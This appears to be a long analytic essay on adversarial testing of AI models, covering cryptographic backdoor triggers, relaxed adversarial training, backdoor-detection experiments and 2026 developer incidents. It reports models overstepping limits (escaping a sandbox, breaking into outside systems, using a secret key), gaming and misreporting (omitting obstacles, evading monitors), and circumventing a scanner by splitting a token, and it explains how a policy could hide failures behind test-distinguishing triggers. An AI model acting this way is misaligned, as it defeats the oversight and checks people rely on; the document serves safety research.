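| 10,000 | 0.999 |

After a clean test with N = 10,000, the bound guarantees only that the policy fails in at most 99.9% of uses. The test can still be informative, but only if we also assume that the attacker's scores rank failing inputs near the top. A conditional failure breaks that assumption if the attacker scores its trigger as harmless.

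The total variation distance (TV) also measures how recognisable a test is. An ideal observer shown one input, equally likely to come from the test or from real use, can guess its source correctly with probability (1 + TV)/2. That probability is 62.5% when the attacker picks the riskier of two inputs and 99.95% when it picks the riskiest of 10,000. A real policy would need something like the attacker's own scores to guess well, but test inputs become easier to distinguish from real ones as the attacker searches harder.

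Even a distance of zero would leave a problem. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger considers a policy that is trying to misbehave in use but can't tell use from testing. Its best strategy is to misbehave at random. If it behaves well at each step with probability a, it passes n test steps with probability aⁿ and misbehaves at least once in m steps of use with probability 1 − aᵐ. Its chance of passing and then misbehaving is largest when aᵐ = n/(n + m), so such a policy, if it passes, will misbehave in use with probability m/(n + m). With equal amounts of testing and use, that is 50%. Reducing it to 1% takes about 100 times as much testing as use, which is not feasible for a widely used product. Ofria's digital organisms evolved much the same strategy, performing tasks only some of the time.

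### Triggers that are easy to check and hard to produce

Hubinger also discusses an example from Christiano in which the attacker has almost no chance. It uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge. The number is the product of two primes, and nobody has published them. Imagine a policy that follows this rule:

```
if the input contains whole numbers a and b, both above 1,
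   with a × b = RSA-2048:
       do something catastrophic
otherwise:
       do what the developers want
```

A policy can check whether two numbers are the factors of RSA-2048 with one multiplication, without having the factors stored. No publicly known method would let an attacker find those factors in a practical amount of time on existing computers.

Random search would almost certainly fail here, because a random number of the right length (1,024 binary digits) has less than one chance in 10³⁰⁷ of being one of the factors. A learned attacker does no better. Earlier versions of the policy never failed in this way, so the attacker has no past failures to learn from. The policy also behaves the same whether a guess is wrong in every digit or only in the last one, so the attacker can't improve a guess step by step.

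Seeing the product inside the policy would hardly help. Anyone can pick a number, divide RSA-2048 by it and round the result to get a pair whose product is extremely close to RSA-2048, but such a pair is usually no nearer to the true factors than any other.

Running more rounds therefore doesn't change the risk from this failure mode. The risk isn't zero, because someone may eventually publish the factors, and the policy may then read them on a web page while doing its job.

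The same problem arises with any condition that is easier to check than to bring about. Hubinger also gives the example of a policy that misbehaves only when its input shows that a certain day has passed. Testers can enter a false date or invent future news, but a capable policy may misbehave only on evidence that is harder to fake. A trigger could also be something that may not exist, such as a counterexample to an unproved conjecture. Testers who learned of such a rule couldn't even establish that the policy has a failure, whereas with RSA-2048 they could at least be sure that a triggering input exists.

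### Undetectable backdoors

A *backdoor* is a conditional failure that someone planted deliberately. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that a dishonest contractor can hide one from a client who tests the finished model.

Their most general construction uses a digital signature scheme, in which only the holder of a secret key can sign messages but anyone can check a signature. The contractor adds a signature check to an ordinary classifier. If one part of the input is a valid signature for the rest, the classifier changes its answer. Otherwise it works as before. The contractor can slightly change any input so that it passes the check.

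A client who can only submit inputs and look at the answers can't feasibly find any input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, because that would amount to forging a signature. An adversarial gate would therefore pass the altered classifier practically as often as the original. The proof assumes that secure signature schemes exist. They do if there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

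A client who can read the model's weights might notice the signature check. Another construction by Goldwasser and colleagues hides the backdoor from this client too, but only in some simple models that learn from randomly generated features. The contractor trains the model honestly but draws the random numbers from a doctored distribution. The client could tell this distribution from the proper one only by solving *continuous learning with errors*, which is hard if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. A variant for networks with one hidden layer assumes that it is hard to detect a faint pattern confined to a few coordinates of noisy data (the sparse PCA problem). These proofs don't cover deep networks such as language models.

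### Where the hardness assumptions stand

In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, grows exponentially with the number of variables. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that OpenAI's algorithm takes subexponential time and also counts the solutions exactly.

The refutation doesn't affect the backdoor proofs, because none of them relies on the hypothesis. They assume only that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve the underlying problem, and subexponential time can be much longer than polynomial time. Suppose 3-SAT with n variables took 2 to the power n/log₂ n steps. Factoring RSA-2048, written as a 3-SAT problem using ordinary long multiplication, involves more than a million variables, so the algorithm would need more than 2⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps. Trying every possible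 factor would take only about 2¹⁰²³ steps.

Cryptographers rely on functions that have survived attack so far, but nobody has proved that any of them is truly one-way (*Researchers Identify 'Master Problem' Underlying All Cryptography*, Quanta Magazine, 2022). A proof that P = NP (roughly, that every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve) would rule out one-way functions, but that question is still open. Even with such a proof, the effect on cryptography would depend on how efficient the new algorithms were (Knodel, *How to Respond Not if but When*, 2026).

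On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found with unreleased Claude models, that in theory solves some problems on structured lattices much faster than earlier methods. It is useless in practice. Independent researchers told NPR that the attack would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026).

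Continuous learning with errors rests on unstructured lattices. Anthropic found no better attack on mainstream systems built on these lattices, and its other three papers raised its confidence in them, according to statements thezvi quotes in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. A fast quantum algorithm for unstructured lattices has separately been claimed, but the derivation of its exact parameters has not been written out for others to check. Neither development gives a tester with today's computers a way to find the backdoor. The sparse PCA assumption also concerns polynomial-time algorithms, so the 3-SAT result doesn't refute it.

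RSA-2048 may be less secure than it was. A paper from 23 November describes using AI to make a theoretical quantum attack on it more efficient, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors*. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency said that AI companies had privately reported discoveries affecting some existing cryptographic systems. Eurasia Review's *The NSA’s Quantum Warning Should Change What The World Buys* (2026) notes that the official statements don't name the algorithms or announce a break of RSA-2048. The agency and two other US government bodies said the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat", in a joint statement quoted in CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

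If someone factors RSA-2048, testers who think of it can add the factors to their tests, but this helps only against this one trigger. The contractor in Goldwasser and colleagues' proof can pick any signature scheme that is still secure. Publishing the factors would also make the trigger more likely to appear in use.

### Describing the trigger instead of producing it

Testers might get round the difficulty with *relaxed adversarial training*, an idea of Christiano's that Hubinger develops. The attacker only has to *describe* a situation in which the policy would fail. "An input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" is a valid description, even though nobody can write the input. An overseer then judges whether the policy would behave badly in that situation, and training penalises the policy if so.

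Christiano sets two requirements for the descriptions of inputs that an attacker may use. It should be fairly easy for a good policy to avoid failing under any of them, and if a policy does fail under one, the attacker should be able to find that description easily. The first requirement rules out descriptions such as "inputs that would make the policy want to kill everyone", since no policy could behave well under it.

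Hubinger would allow almost any description but give each one a weight. The penalty is roughly

P(the description comes true in use) × P(the policy fails, given that it does)

If the overseer thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the factors will turn up in use, and a 90% chance that the policy would then fail, the penalty is the product of the two, 0.0009. Far-fetched descriptions add little to the penalty because the situations they describe are so unlikely to occur.

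The difficulty is now in the second factor. The overseer can't run the policy on the prime factors of RSA-2048, so it has to predict the policy's behaviour by examining its internals. Hubinger gives two reasons why this may be feasible. The overseer can ignore any condition the policy can't check, and because his overseer is a strengthened version of the same model, it should know about every condition the policy knows about. But because they share a model, a badly misaligned policy might also corrupt its overseer. The scheme also depends on tools for reading a network's internals that still work when the network is trying to deceive them. Hubinger presents the scheme as a research agenda and these as open problems.

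### What a harmful policy must already be doing

Christiano has a further argument for looking inside the policy, which applies to *malign* failures, where the policy does harm deliberately. To do serious damage on purpose, a policy has to act intelligently. Gradient descent makes a network intelligent only by improving what it does on training inputs, so a part that never does anything in training cannot become capable. A malign failure must therefore use parts that are already active in training, where they happen to produce good behaviour.

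He illustrates this with aliens who breed humans to solve mathematics problems. Judging by behaviour alone, the aliens might conclude that humans always solve whatever they are given. If the aliens could look inside the humans' heads, they might find that some solve problems only because they expect to be killed otherwise. Those humans would have that thought on every ordinary working day, although they would rebel only when they could escape.

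By this argument, testers may not need the factors of RSA-2048 to detect a policy that would misbehave on seeing them. A policy that is waiting for a safe moment to misbehave has to maintain a plan to do so, and that plan may be visible while the policy answers everyday questions. Training would not have to build in the trigger separately, because a capable policy could think of it and check for it using general arithmetic skills.

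Christiano calls this reasoning extremely subtle and easy to get wrong. It implies that something must be active in training, but not that anybody will recognise it. He also warns against using the new tools in the revision loop. If developers repeatedly correct whatever they can see, they may remove only the failures they understand and leave the rest. He would treat a potential catastrophe found with these tools as a near miss and a reason to rethink the project. The argument doesn't cover accidents, or harm so simple that it needs no skill, such as printing a stored password.

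### Finding a trigger's neighbourhood

Several experiments in 2026 looked for backdoors by examining models' internals. Some methods need examples of the trigger, so they can't help when the trigger is unknown. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, isolated a backdoor that depended on the year given in the prompt, but used labelled prompts with and without the triggering year to do so.

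Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, look for a backdoor without needing a prompt that sets it off. They take a suspect model and a public model that they assume to be clean, and train the public model to reproduce the suspect's internal activity on around 10,000 ordinary chat prompts. It learns the suspect's normal processing but not the hidden behaviour, because the ordinary prompts almost never come near the trigger. The testers then run both models on a wide range of new prompts and look for those where the internal activity still differs.

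One of their models quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. They scored 518 groups of ten prompts, none of which matched the trigger exactly. Prompts that were merely about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the ordinary level of mismatch, and prompts expressing an obsession with another fictional series scored 2.7 above it. A tester who saw both near the top of the list could make a good guess at the trigger. In all eight backdoored models, the method ranked the relevant groups much better than chance.

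Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to hide the Harry Potter backdoor by training the suspect model to keep its internal activity close to the clean model's. The Harry Potter group dropped from first place to between 9th and 86th, but the backdoor then worked at most 48% of the time when triggered, down from 100%. They tried this on only one backdoor.

The method depends on there being other prompts close in meaning to the trigger. A password or an arbitrary string has none, so Haselhorst and colleagues don't expect to find such triggers from general prompts. They tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and they deliberately placed a few of the prompt groups near the triggers. The signal was strong for most of the behaviours that researchers had planted, including those planted by other teams. It was much weaker for suspected political censorship in two released Chinese models,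 modest in one and barely better than chance in the other. Nobody is known to have planted that censorship deliberately.

A policy that fails only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048 falls between one triggered by a topic and one triggered by a password. To check for the factors, the policy has to multiply the numbers it sees, including wrong ones, which testers can easily supply. The multiplication might show up as unusual activity even though the failure never occurs. Nobody seems to have tried looking for it, and testers would still need to include pairs of very large numbers among their prompts.

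Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared methods that examine what fine-tuning changed. In a model with 4 billion parameters, they planted five kinds of backdoor, such as one that made it bring up whales. The best method subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones, finds the main directions of change and translates each into a ranked list of words. It required no triggered input, and in 11 of 12 settings a word naming the hidden behaviour was among the top ten.

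Half of those settings used versions trained to leave no trace on ordinary prompts. That training badly weakened the methods that compare the two models' activity or output, but had little effect on the best weight-based method. Reordering a network's hidden units leaves its behaviour unchanged but makes all the weights look different. This hid the backdoor from the weight-based methods but not from the others, so no single method withstood both tricks.

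A method for finding the trigger itself gave a more ambiguous result. When the hidden behaviour didn't dominate the training data, the method ranked the trigger first or second among all the words in the model's vocabulary. But it did equally well on a control model trained on the same trigger with normal answers. The method finds words that fine-tuning made the model sensitive to, and a tester still has to check whether that sensitivity does any harm. Petrowitsch and colleagues also chose the target word in advance to score the methods, whereas a real tester has to pick it out of long lists.

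Both approaches need a clean model for comparison. Developers who test their own policy usually have earlier versions of it, but if those already contain the conditional failure, the comparison may not reveal it.

### How likely ordinary training is to produce such triggers

Nearly all the backdoors in these experiments were planted on purpose. There is little direct evidence on how often ordinary training gives rise to triggers that are truly hard to produce, so an estimate has to rest on how training works.

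A rule about RSA-2048 is very unlikely to arise by accident. The trigger never appears in training, so a policy with the rule earns the same reward as one without it, and gradient descent does not push the policy toward learning it. The conditional failures that Dubiński and colleagues found after common kinds of fine-tuning had triggers such as a request for a Python string or a question about fishing. Testers could produce these in seconds once they had thought of them. For accidental failures, the main difficulty is guessing the trigger, and more varied attackers and searches of the model's internals can help.

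A malicious insider or supplier could deliberately plant a cryptographic trigger, and a record of failed attacks would not be evidence that the trigger is absent. A policy that was already scheming could also adopt one, without any training on it, to confirm that it was no longer under test. How likely this is depends on how likely training is to produce scheming policies, which is the base rate that developers hoped to learn from the test.

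Such a policy could instead fail only when it detects signs of real use that are hard to fake, such as years of consistent company email, a payment that clears at a real bank, or news that agrees across thousands of websites. Testers can imitate some of these signs with enough effort. Unlike the factors of RSA-2048, the signs also appear every day in ordinary use, so a failure that depends on them could occur without a mathematical breakthrough.

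## Ways of running the loop that keep a pass informative

Developers can't make an attacker find a trigger that nobody knows how to produce, but they do control other things that can make a pass less informative, such as which tests they reuse, how many policies they try and what they do after a failure. In 2026, OpenAI published enough about its own testing to show how some of these choices work in practice.

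### Keeping tests and attackers held out

A held-out test is one whose results developers have not used to train, patch or choose the policy. It avoids the problem of a test becoming less informative with reuse, and it exposes patches that work only on the inputs the attacker found. Developers can also hold out attackers, by patching against one group and running a second group only on the finished policy. If the policy resists the first group much better than the second, the patches were too narrow.

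According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), half the prompts in each fixed jailbreak test came from an attacker that had supplied no training data. OpenAI also used held-out attackers that adapt over several conversation turns. The scoring was much like a strict gate, in that when an attacker is allowed n attempts, the model succeeds only if it withstands all n. GPT-6 Astra did better than earlier models against these attackers, even though they were quite different from those used in training.

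The same document contains the clearest statement from a developer about which alignment tests it kept out of training. One of these tests concerns Auto-review, a second model that blocks unsafe commands in OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. Each run begins just after Auto-review has refused a request, and the tested model fails if it retries a similar command or works around the refusal. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in 5% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none. In another test, where the obstacle is a warning or an access error, the failure rate fell from 64% for Sol to 19% for Astra. OpenAI built both tests after Astra had finished training. It added some of these details six days after publishing the document.

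Developers can't train a model on a test built after its training, but they can still use the test to choose among several finished versions. Once the results influence how they train the next model, the test is no longer held out for that model. They should then retire it to a list of old tests, much as OpenAI keeps checking new models against jailbreaks from earlier rounds. A failure on a retired test still shows that an old fault has come back, but a pass shows little.

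The main drawback of holding back tests is that developers can't use them to find faults, so they learn less about what to repair. They also have to keep building new tests, and the supply of unused ones limits the number of attempts. A team with three unused tests can give three policies a fresh final test before it starts reusing old ones.

### Limiting and recording redraws

Redrawing keeps the test out of training, but a pass is weaker evidence after each failed attempt. Developers can counter this by limiting the number of attempts. The table shows the outcome if they give up after a set number of failures, using the earlier illustration in which it is equally likely that none of their ideas work or that 20% of them do.

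| Attempts allowed | Run an aligned policy | Run a misaligned policy | Run nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 82% |
| 3 | 21% | 23% | 57% |
| 5 | 27% | 32% | 41% |
| 10 | 33% | 47% | 20% |
| No limit | 35% | 65% | 0% |

Removing a limit of five attempts raises the chance of running an aligned policy by 8 percentage points and the chance of running a misaligned one by 33. Even on the first attempt, a policy that passes is as likely to be misaligned as aligned. Developers who think a misaligned policy would do more harm than an aligned one would do good therefore need a better test before they run any policy.

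A redraw takes less work if developers can return to a version saved before the fault arose. If a fault persists once it has appeared, they can find its origin by testing the middle version, then the middle of whichever half contains the change. With 64 saved versions, this takes about six tests. However, some traits grow gradually, as reward-seeking did in o3, and an early version may be too weak to show a fault it already has. Developers also have to change something before they resume training, or the same fault will probably return.

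The published reply to MacDermott suggests that developers apply a good test to throwaway runs to learn which training ideas to abandon, then train the final policy with the best of the rest. The reply argues that this is always better than redrawing until a policy passes. It also recommends testing early in training, when a model is less able to fake a good result. Smaller runs take less compute, though an idea that works on a small model may fail on a large one.

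A limit on attempts means little unless developers record every attempt. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) describes an industry practice called "benchmaxxing", in which companies re-run evaluations under different conditions to get the highest score. The article raises this only as a possible explanation for Astra's improved scores. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained that OpenAI gave barely any details of one internal test of false statements, not even the number of questions.

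Developers can also have good reasons to rerun a test. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a health benchmark after finding that it had set up the test wrongly, and recorded the change in a public log. Outsiders can judge such a correction only if they see both results and the reason. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI now recommends tamper-proof storage for transcripts of what its agents do in training. Storing test results the same way would make it harder to leave out a failed attempt.

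### From GPT-6.1 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had become less lazy but fell short on staying within its scope and authorisation and on telling users what work it had done (The Business Times, *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*). Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that in some cases the model turned to outside tools without permission, even when this could be unsafe.

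The gate stopped a commercial release, but what happened next is less clear. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI planned to investigate the cause of the decline while it continued refining the underlying model. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* says OpenAI planned to run more reinforcement learning on the same base for later GPT-6 models. Both reports rely on the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI didn't say whether it would keep testing GPT-6.1 Astra internally, according to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*.

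GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares its performance with that of GPT-6 Astra, the previous Astra release. The safety results that thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* use the same comparison. The two models did about equally well on most alignment tests, but GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports and showed more signs of recognising tests. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors of its written reasoning.

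The omitted obstacles look related to one of Jain's two reasons for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra may still have been much better in this respect, but OpenAI does not appear to have published scores that would allow a comparison. thezvi expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he takes the similar alignment scores as a sign that developers are losing ground.

OpenAI also does not appear to have said whether GPT-6.2 Astra came from the same base as GPT-6.1 Astra, how many versions it tested in between, or whether it trained on the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed. Without these facts, nobody outside the company can tell whether the second result followed a redraw, a patch or training against the test. It is also unclear which tests were still held out by then. The statements about GPT-6 Astra don't settle this, because OpenAI had already used those tests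 by the time it trained the later models.

### Treating a caught catastrophe as a near miss

Christiano advises developers who look inside a policy and find a potential catastrophe to treat it as a near miss and rework the project instead of training the warning away, unless they are very confident in their methods. Simple arithmetic supports this advice. If the developers' tools detect half of the policies that contain a harmful plan, then for every such policy they catch, they have missed one on average. If the tools detect only a fifth, they have missed four. Repairing the policy they caught does nothing about the others, so the discovery matters mainly as evidence about the training process.

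OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a partial response. Some OpenAI staff had access to a model that could work alone for very long periods. The model was told to post its results only to Slack, but it also followed a benchmark's instructions to post them publicly on GitHub, and spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox to do so. In another case, a scanner detected an access token and blocked the model. The model then split the token in two and reassembled it later so that the scanner wouldn't detect it.

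OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this kind of behaviour. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training the model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. This training is more promising than penalising the model for posting to GitHub, because it should also help with instructions the tests don't cover.

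There is little published evidence that the repair worked. OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and found that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions and missed only low-severity ones. The replay tests the monitor as much as the model, and it uses cases the developers already knew. OpenAI also reports no serious circumvention of safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access, which is better evidence but covers only limited internal use.

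In a more serious incident in July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. The stricter security requirements caused significant costs and delays.

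This willingness to stop is close to Christiano's advice, but much of the work went into containing and monitoring models, which limits the damage from a bad policy without making the next one better. These measures also need testing. In September, an agent got through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions, and the company paused training again.

Near-miss investigations can also fail to find a cause. Developers then have to choose between delaying indefinitely and going ahead with a fault they don't understand. Christiano's advice includes no rule for deciding when the rework is finished.

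### Using several independent attackers

A second attacker helps most when it misses different failures from the first. A single attacker tends to settle on a few methods, and adding another counters this. Comparing what the two find also lets developers roughly estimate how many failures remain. Suppose attacker A finds 20 failures, attacker B finds 15, and 10 of them appear in both sets. B has found half of A's failures, so if the two searches are independent, B has probably found about half of all failures. Since B found 15, there are probably about 30 in total, of which the two attackers have found 25.

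Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch. The estimate of failure modes is too low if there are some that neither attacker can find, because another 30 of these would leave all the counts unchanged. Two attackers built from the same language model, or by the same team, probably share many blind spots.

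In one test, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking challenges and hid a second copy of the answer in a nearby system that they had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on this decoy in 55.4% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra never attacked it. OpenAI designed the test after the Hugging Face incident and says it built no training exercises to match the test, although its training does penalise cheating in general.

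The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) then tried a related situation, in which a simulated hacking challenge appeared to have internet access by accident. This time Astra did attack systems outside the challenge. It wrote malicious code for an open-source project and created fake identities to deceive the project's developers, all inside the simulation. This happened in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

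These results may overstate the danger, because Astra often considered, correctly, that the environment might be simulated. OpenAI reports that AISI is running further experiments on how much this affected Astra's actions. The clean result on the decoy has a similar weakness, because Astra often reasoned about whether that task was meant to be impossible. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that Astra could pass many of OpenAI's published tests without being aligned. AISI's findings don't settle whether it could, but they show that zero attacks in one test is compatible with a 12% attack rate in a similar one.

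Prompt injection is a milder example. On OpenAI's internal tests, which use its own attacker, GPT-Red, Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect attacks. If 15 attacks at that rate were independent, at least one would succeed about 3% of the time. On a collection of attacks from the security company Gray Swan, the estimated attack success rate over 15 attempts was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two sets of attacks differ in difficulty, so the difference between 3% and 8.5% doesn't measure overfitting. The Gray Swan result is still good evidence that the improvement was real, and it gives a more cautious estimate of the remaining vulnerability.

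Outside testers need time and access. Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra and found that the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra remarked on being tested in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Given how common these remarks were and how short the testing period was, Apollo concluded that the low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

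Two other groups, METR and Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring in the summer of 2026. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the evaluators found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched all the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. If only the developer decides whether a patch has worked, the loop loses much of the benefit of an outside attacker.

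In November, OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi reports that Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months, with access to training data and records of training interventions. Apollo could use those records to check whether a supposedly held-out test influenced training, which testing from outside cannot establish. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a removal affects its conclusions.

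### Making tests resemble real use

AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* divides the clues that reveal a test into those in the environment, such as odd file names or tool responses, and those in the task itself. The researchers simulated the workplace of a coding agent at an AI company. They took real tasks that AISI staff had given to a coding agent, ran summaries of them through the simulation, and asked three Claude models to tell the results from the originals.

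The models couldn't do so reliably, which suggests that the simulated environment contained few signs that it was simulated. But when asked, they could still distinguish alignment tests from harmless real work. An opportunity to sabotage safety research is rare, so it stands out even in a realistic simulation. AISI found no sabotage by any of the three models, but it warns that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success. It says an important next step is to search for failures *while keeping the test realistic*.

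OpenAI avoids invented tasks altogether in one of its tests. OpenAI describes the method, which it calls deployment simulation, roughly as follows.

1. Collect past Codex tasks from OpenAI's own staff, keeping those where it is possible to recover the conversation and the state of the files.
2. Hold the earlier conversation fixed and have the new model produce the next turn.
3. Use another language model to imitate the responses of tools, with the help of a reconstructed copy of the files.
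4. Have a monitor grade each result for misaligned behaviour on a scale from 0 to 4.

On 54,218 tasks, GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without approval. If the flags are independent, a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. In one flagged case, Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

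The simulation is close to real use but not identical. When a judge model compared a simulated Astra run with the original, it picked the simulated one as real 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart. By the same calculation as for the benchmark questions, the total variation distance between the two is at least 0.077. That is more than 100 times Astra's measured rate of serious flags, so applying the general bound to this rate doesn't give a useful guarantee. Some of the distance exists only because other models produced the originals.

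Astra also showed signs of recognising a test in 9.6% of the simulated runs, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI left out every task where either model showed such signs, it still found about 57% fewer serious flags for Astra than for Sol. This suggests that stated recognition doesn't explain the difference, but it doesn't rule out the effect of recognition that is absent from a model's reasoning.

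Even if the simulation were perfect, a run of 54,218 tasks without any failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 18,000. Realistic tests are therefore best for measuring fairly common misbehaviour and for comparing models, while attackers are still needed to find rare failures. The approach also requires a large store of usage records, and records from OpenAI's staff may be a poor guide to what the public does.

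### Inspecting and steering internal activity

If testers can't make a test realistic enough, they can try to change whether the policy treats it as a test. Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, built a language model to check whether this works. They first trained it on documents saying that it writes Python type hints during evaluation but not in deployment. (Type hints are optional notes in a program about what kind of data it handles.) The documents also described a cue that always meant a test. Then they trained the model further to use type hints in evaluation settings.

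The resulting model behaved differently in tests than in use, in a way that is harmless and easy to count. Hua and colleagues then added a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers, to the model's internal activity while it worked. With steering, the model wrote code as it would in deployment, even when the cue was present. They had derived the vector from the original model, before any of this training. Developers could likewise derive one from an early version of a policy, before later training could teach it concealment.

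The experiment shows that steering can reveal behaviour that a policy doesn't show when it recognises a test, in a case where the researchers knew what they were looking for. It doesn't show that steering will work on a policy whose recognition developed by itself or depends on many subtle cues. Steering o3 gave mixed results, so testers should also steer in the opposite direction and with random vectors of the same strength, as a control.

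Like other tests, a steered test becomes less informative as developers reuse it. If they revise a policy until it behaves well under steering, they select for policies whose recognition of tests the steering vector doesn't affect. Cundy and Gleave's weaker lie detector, which also read internal activity, failed in much the same way. It is safest to use an internal signal as a held-out check and to investigate any warning it gives as a near miss.

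OpenAI already uses internal signals as alarms. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's classifiers inspect the model's activity at every token while it works with tools, and pass any concern to automated investigators. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The system adds an estimated 20% to the compute needed to run the models it monitors. An alarm doesn't train the model directly, but if developers repeatedly stop the runs that set it off and continue the others, they still select for runs that it misses.

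The same problem affects a rule that OpenAI proposed in September. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's guidelines call for developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set thresholds that block further progress. The guidelines also recommend keeping a model's written reasoning hidden from automated graders. But if the threshold depends on what a model writes about being tested, a model can pass by no longer mentioning it. Developers would need a separate measure of recognition that they don't use to decide which models continue.

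### Why developers patch anyway

Despite these problems, patching removes real failures. In OpenAI's simulated workplaces, GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended harmful outcome in 18.8% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 3.4%. Unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 6.8%, and destructive actions from 2.9% to none. OpenAI had trained Astra to be careful with such actions, so these tests may make it look safer than it is, but it also received about half as many serious flags in the simulation of real Codex tasks. Users are better off with the improved model even if nobody can say exactly how much safer it is.

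Redrawing until a policy passes is often too expensive. At $10 billion per training run, the figure in the reply to MacDermott, passing his test this way would cost more than $50 billion on average. A redraw may also bring back faults that the developers had already fixed. And a competitor that patches instead will release its model sooner, although OpenAI says its own stricter requirements have slowed its releases.

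An imperfect gate can also catch careless errors. A policy that deletes the wrong files because it misreads instructions doesn't behave better when someone is checking, so an ordinary test will expose it and a later test can show whether a patch has worked. Developers also have to test for the opposite fault. Jain describes a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and having it persist through obstacles, so a patch for overreach can easily make a model give up too soon.

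The case for patching is much weaker when a failure involves getting round a safeguard. OpenAI's long-running model explained, in both its reasoning and its comments to the user, that it was splitting the access token to get past the scanner. Training that penalised the explanation could have left developers with a model that still split the token but no longer said so.
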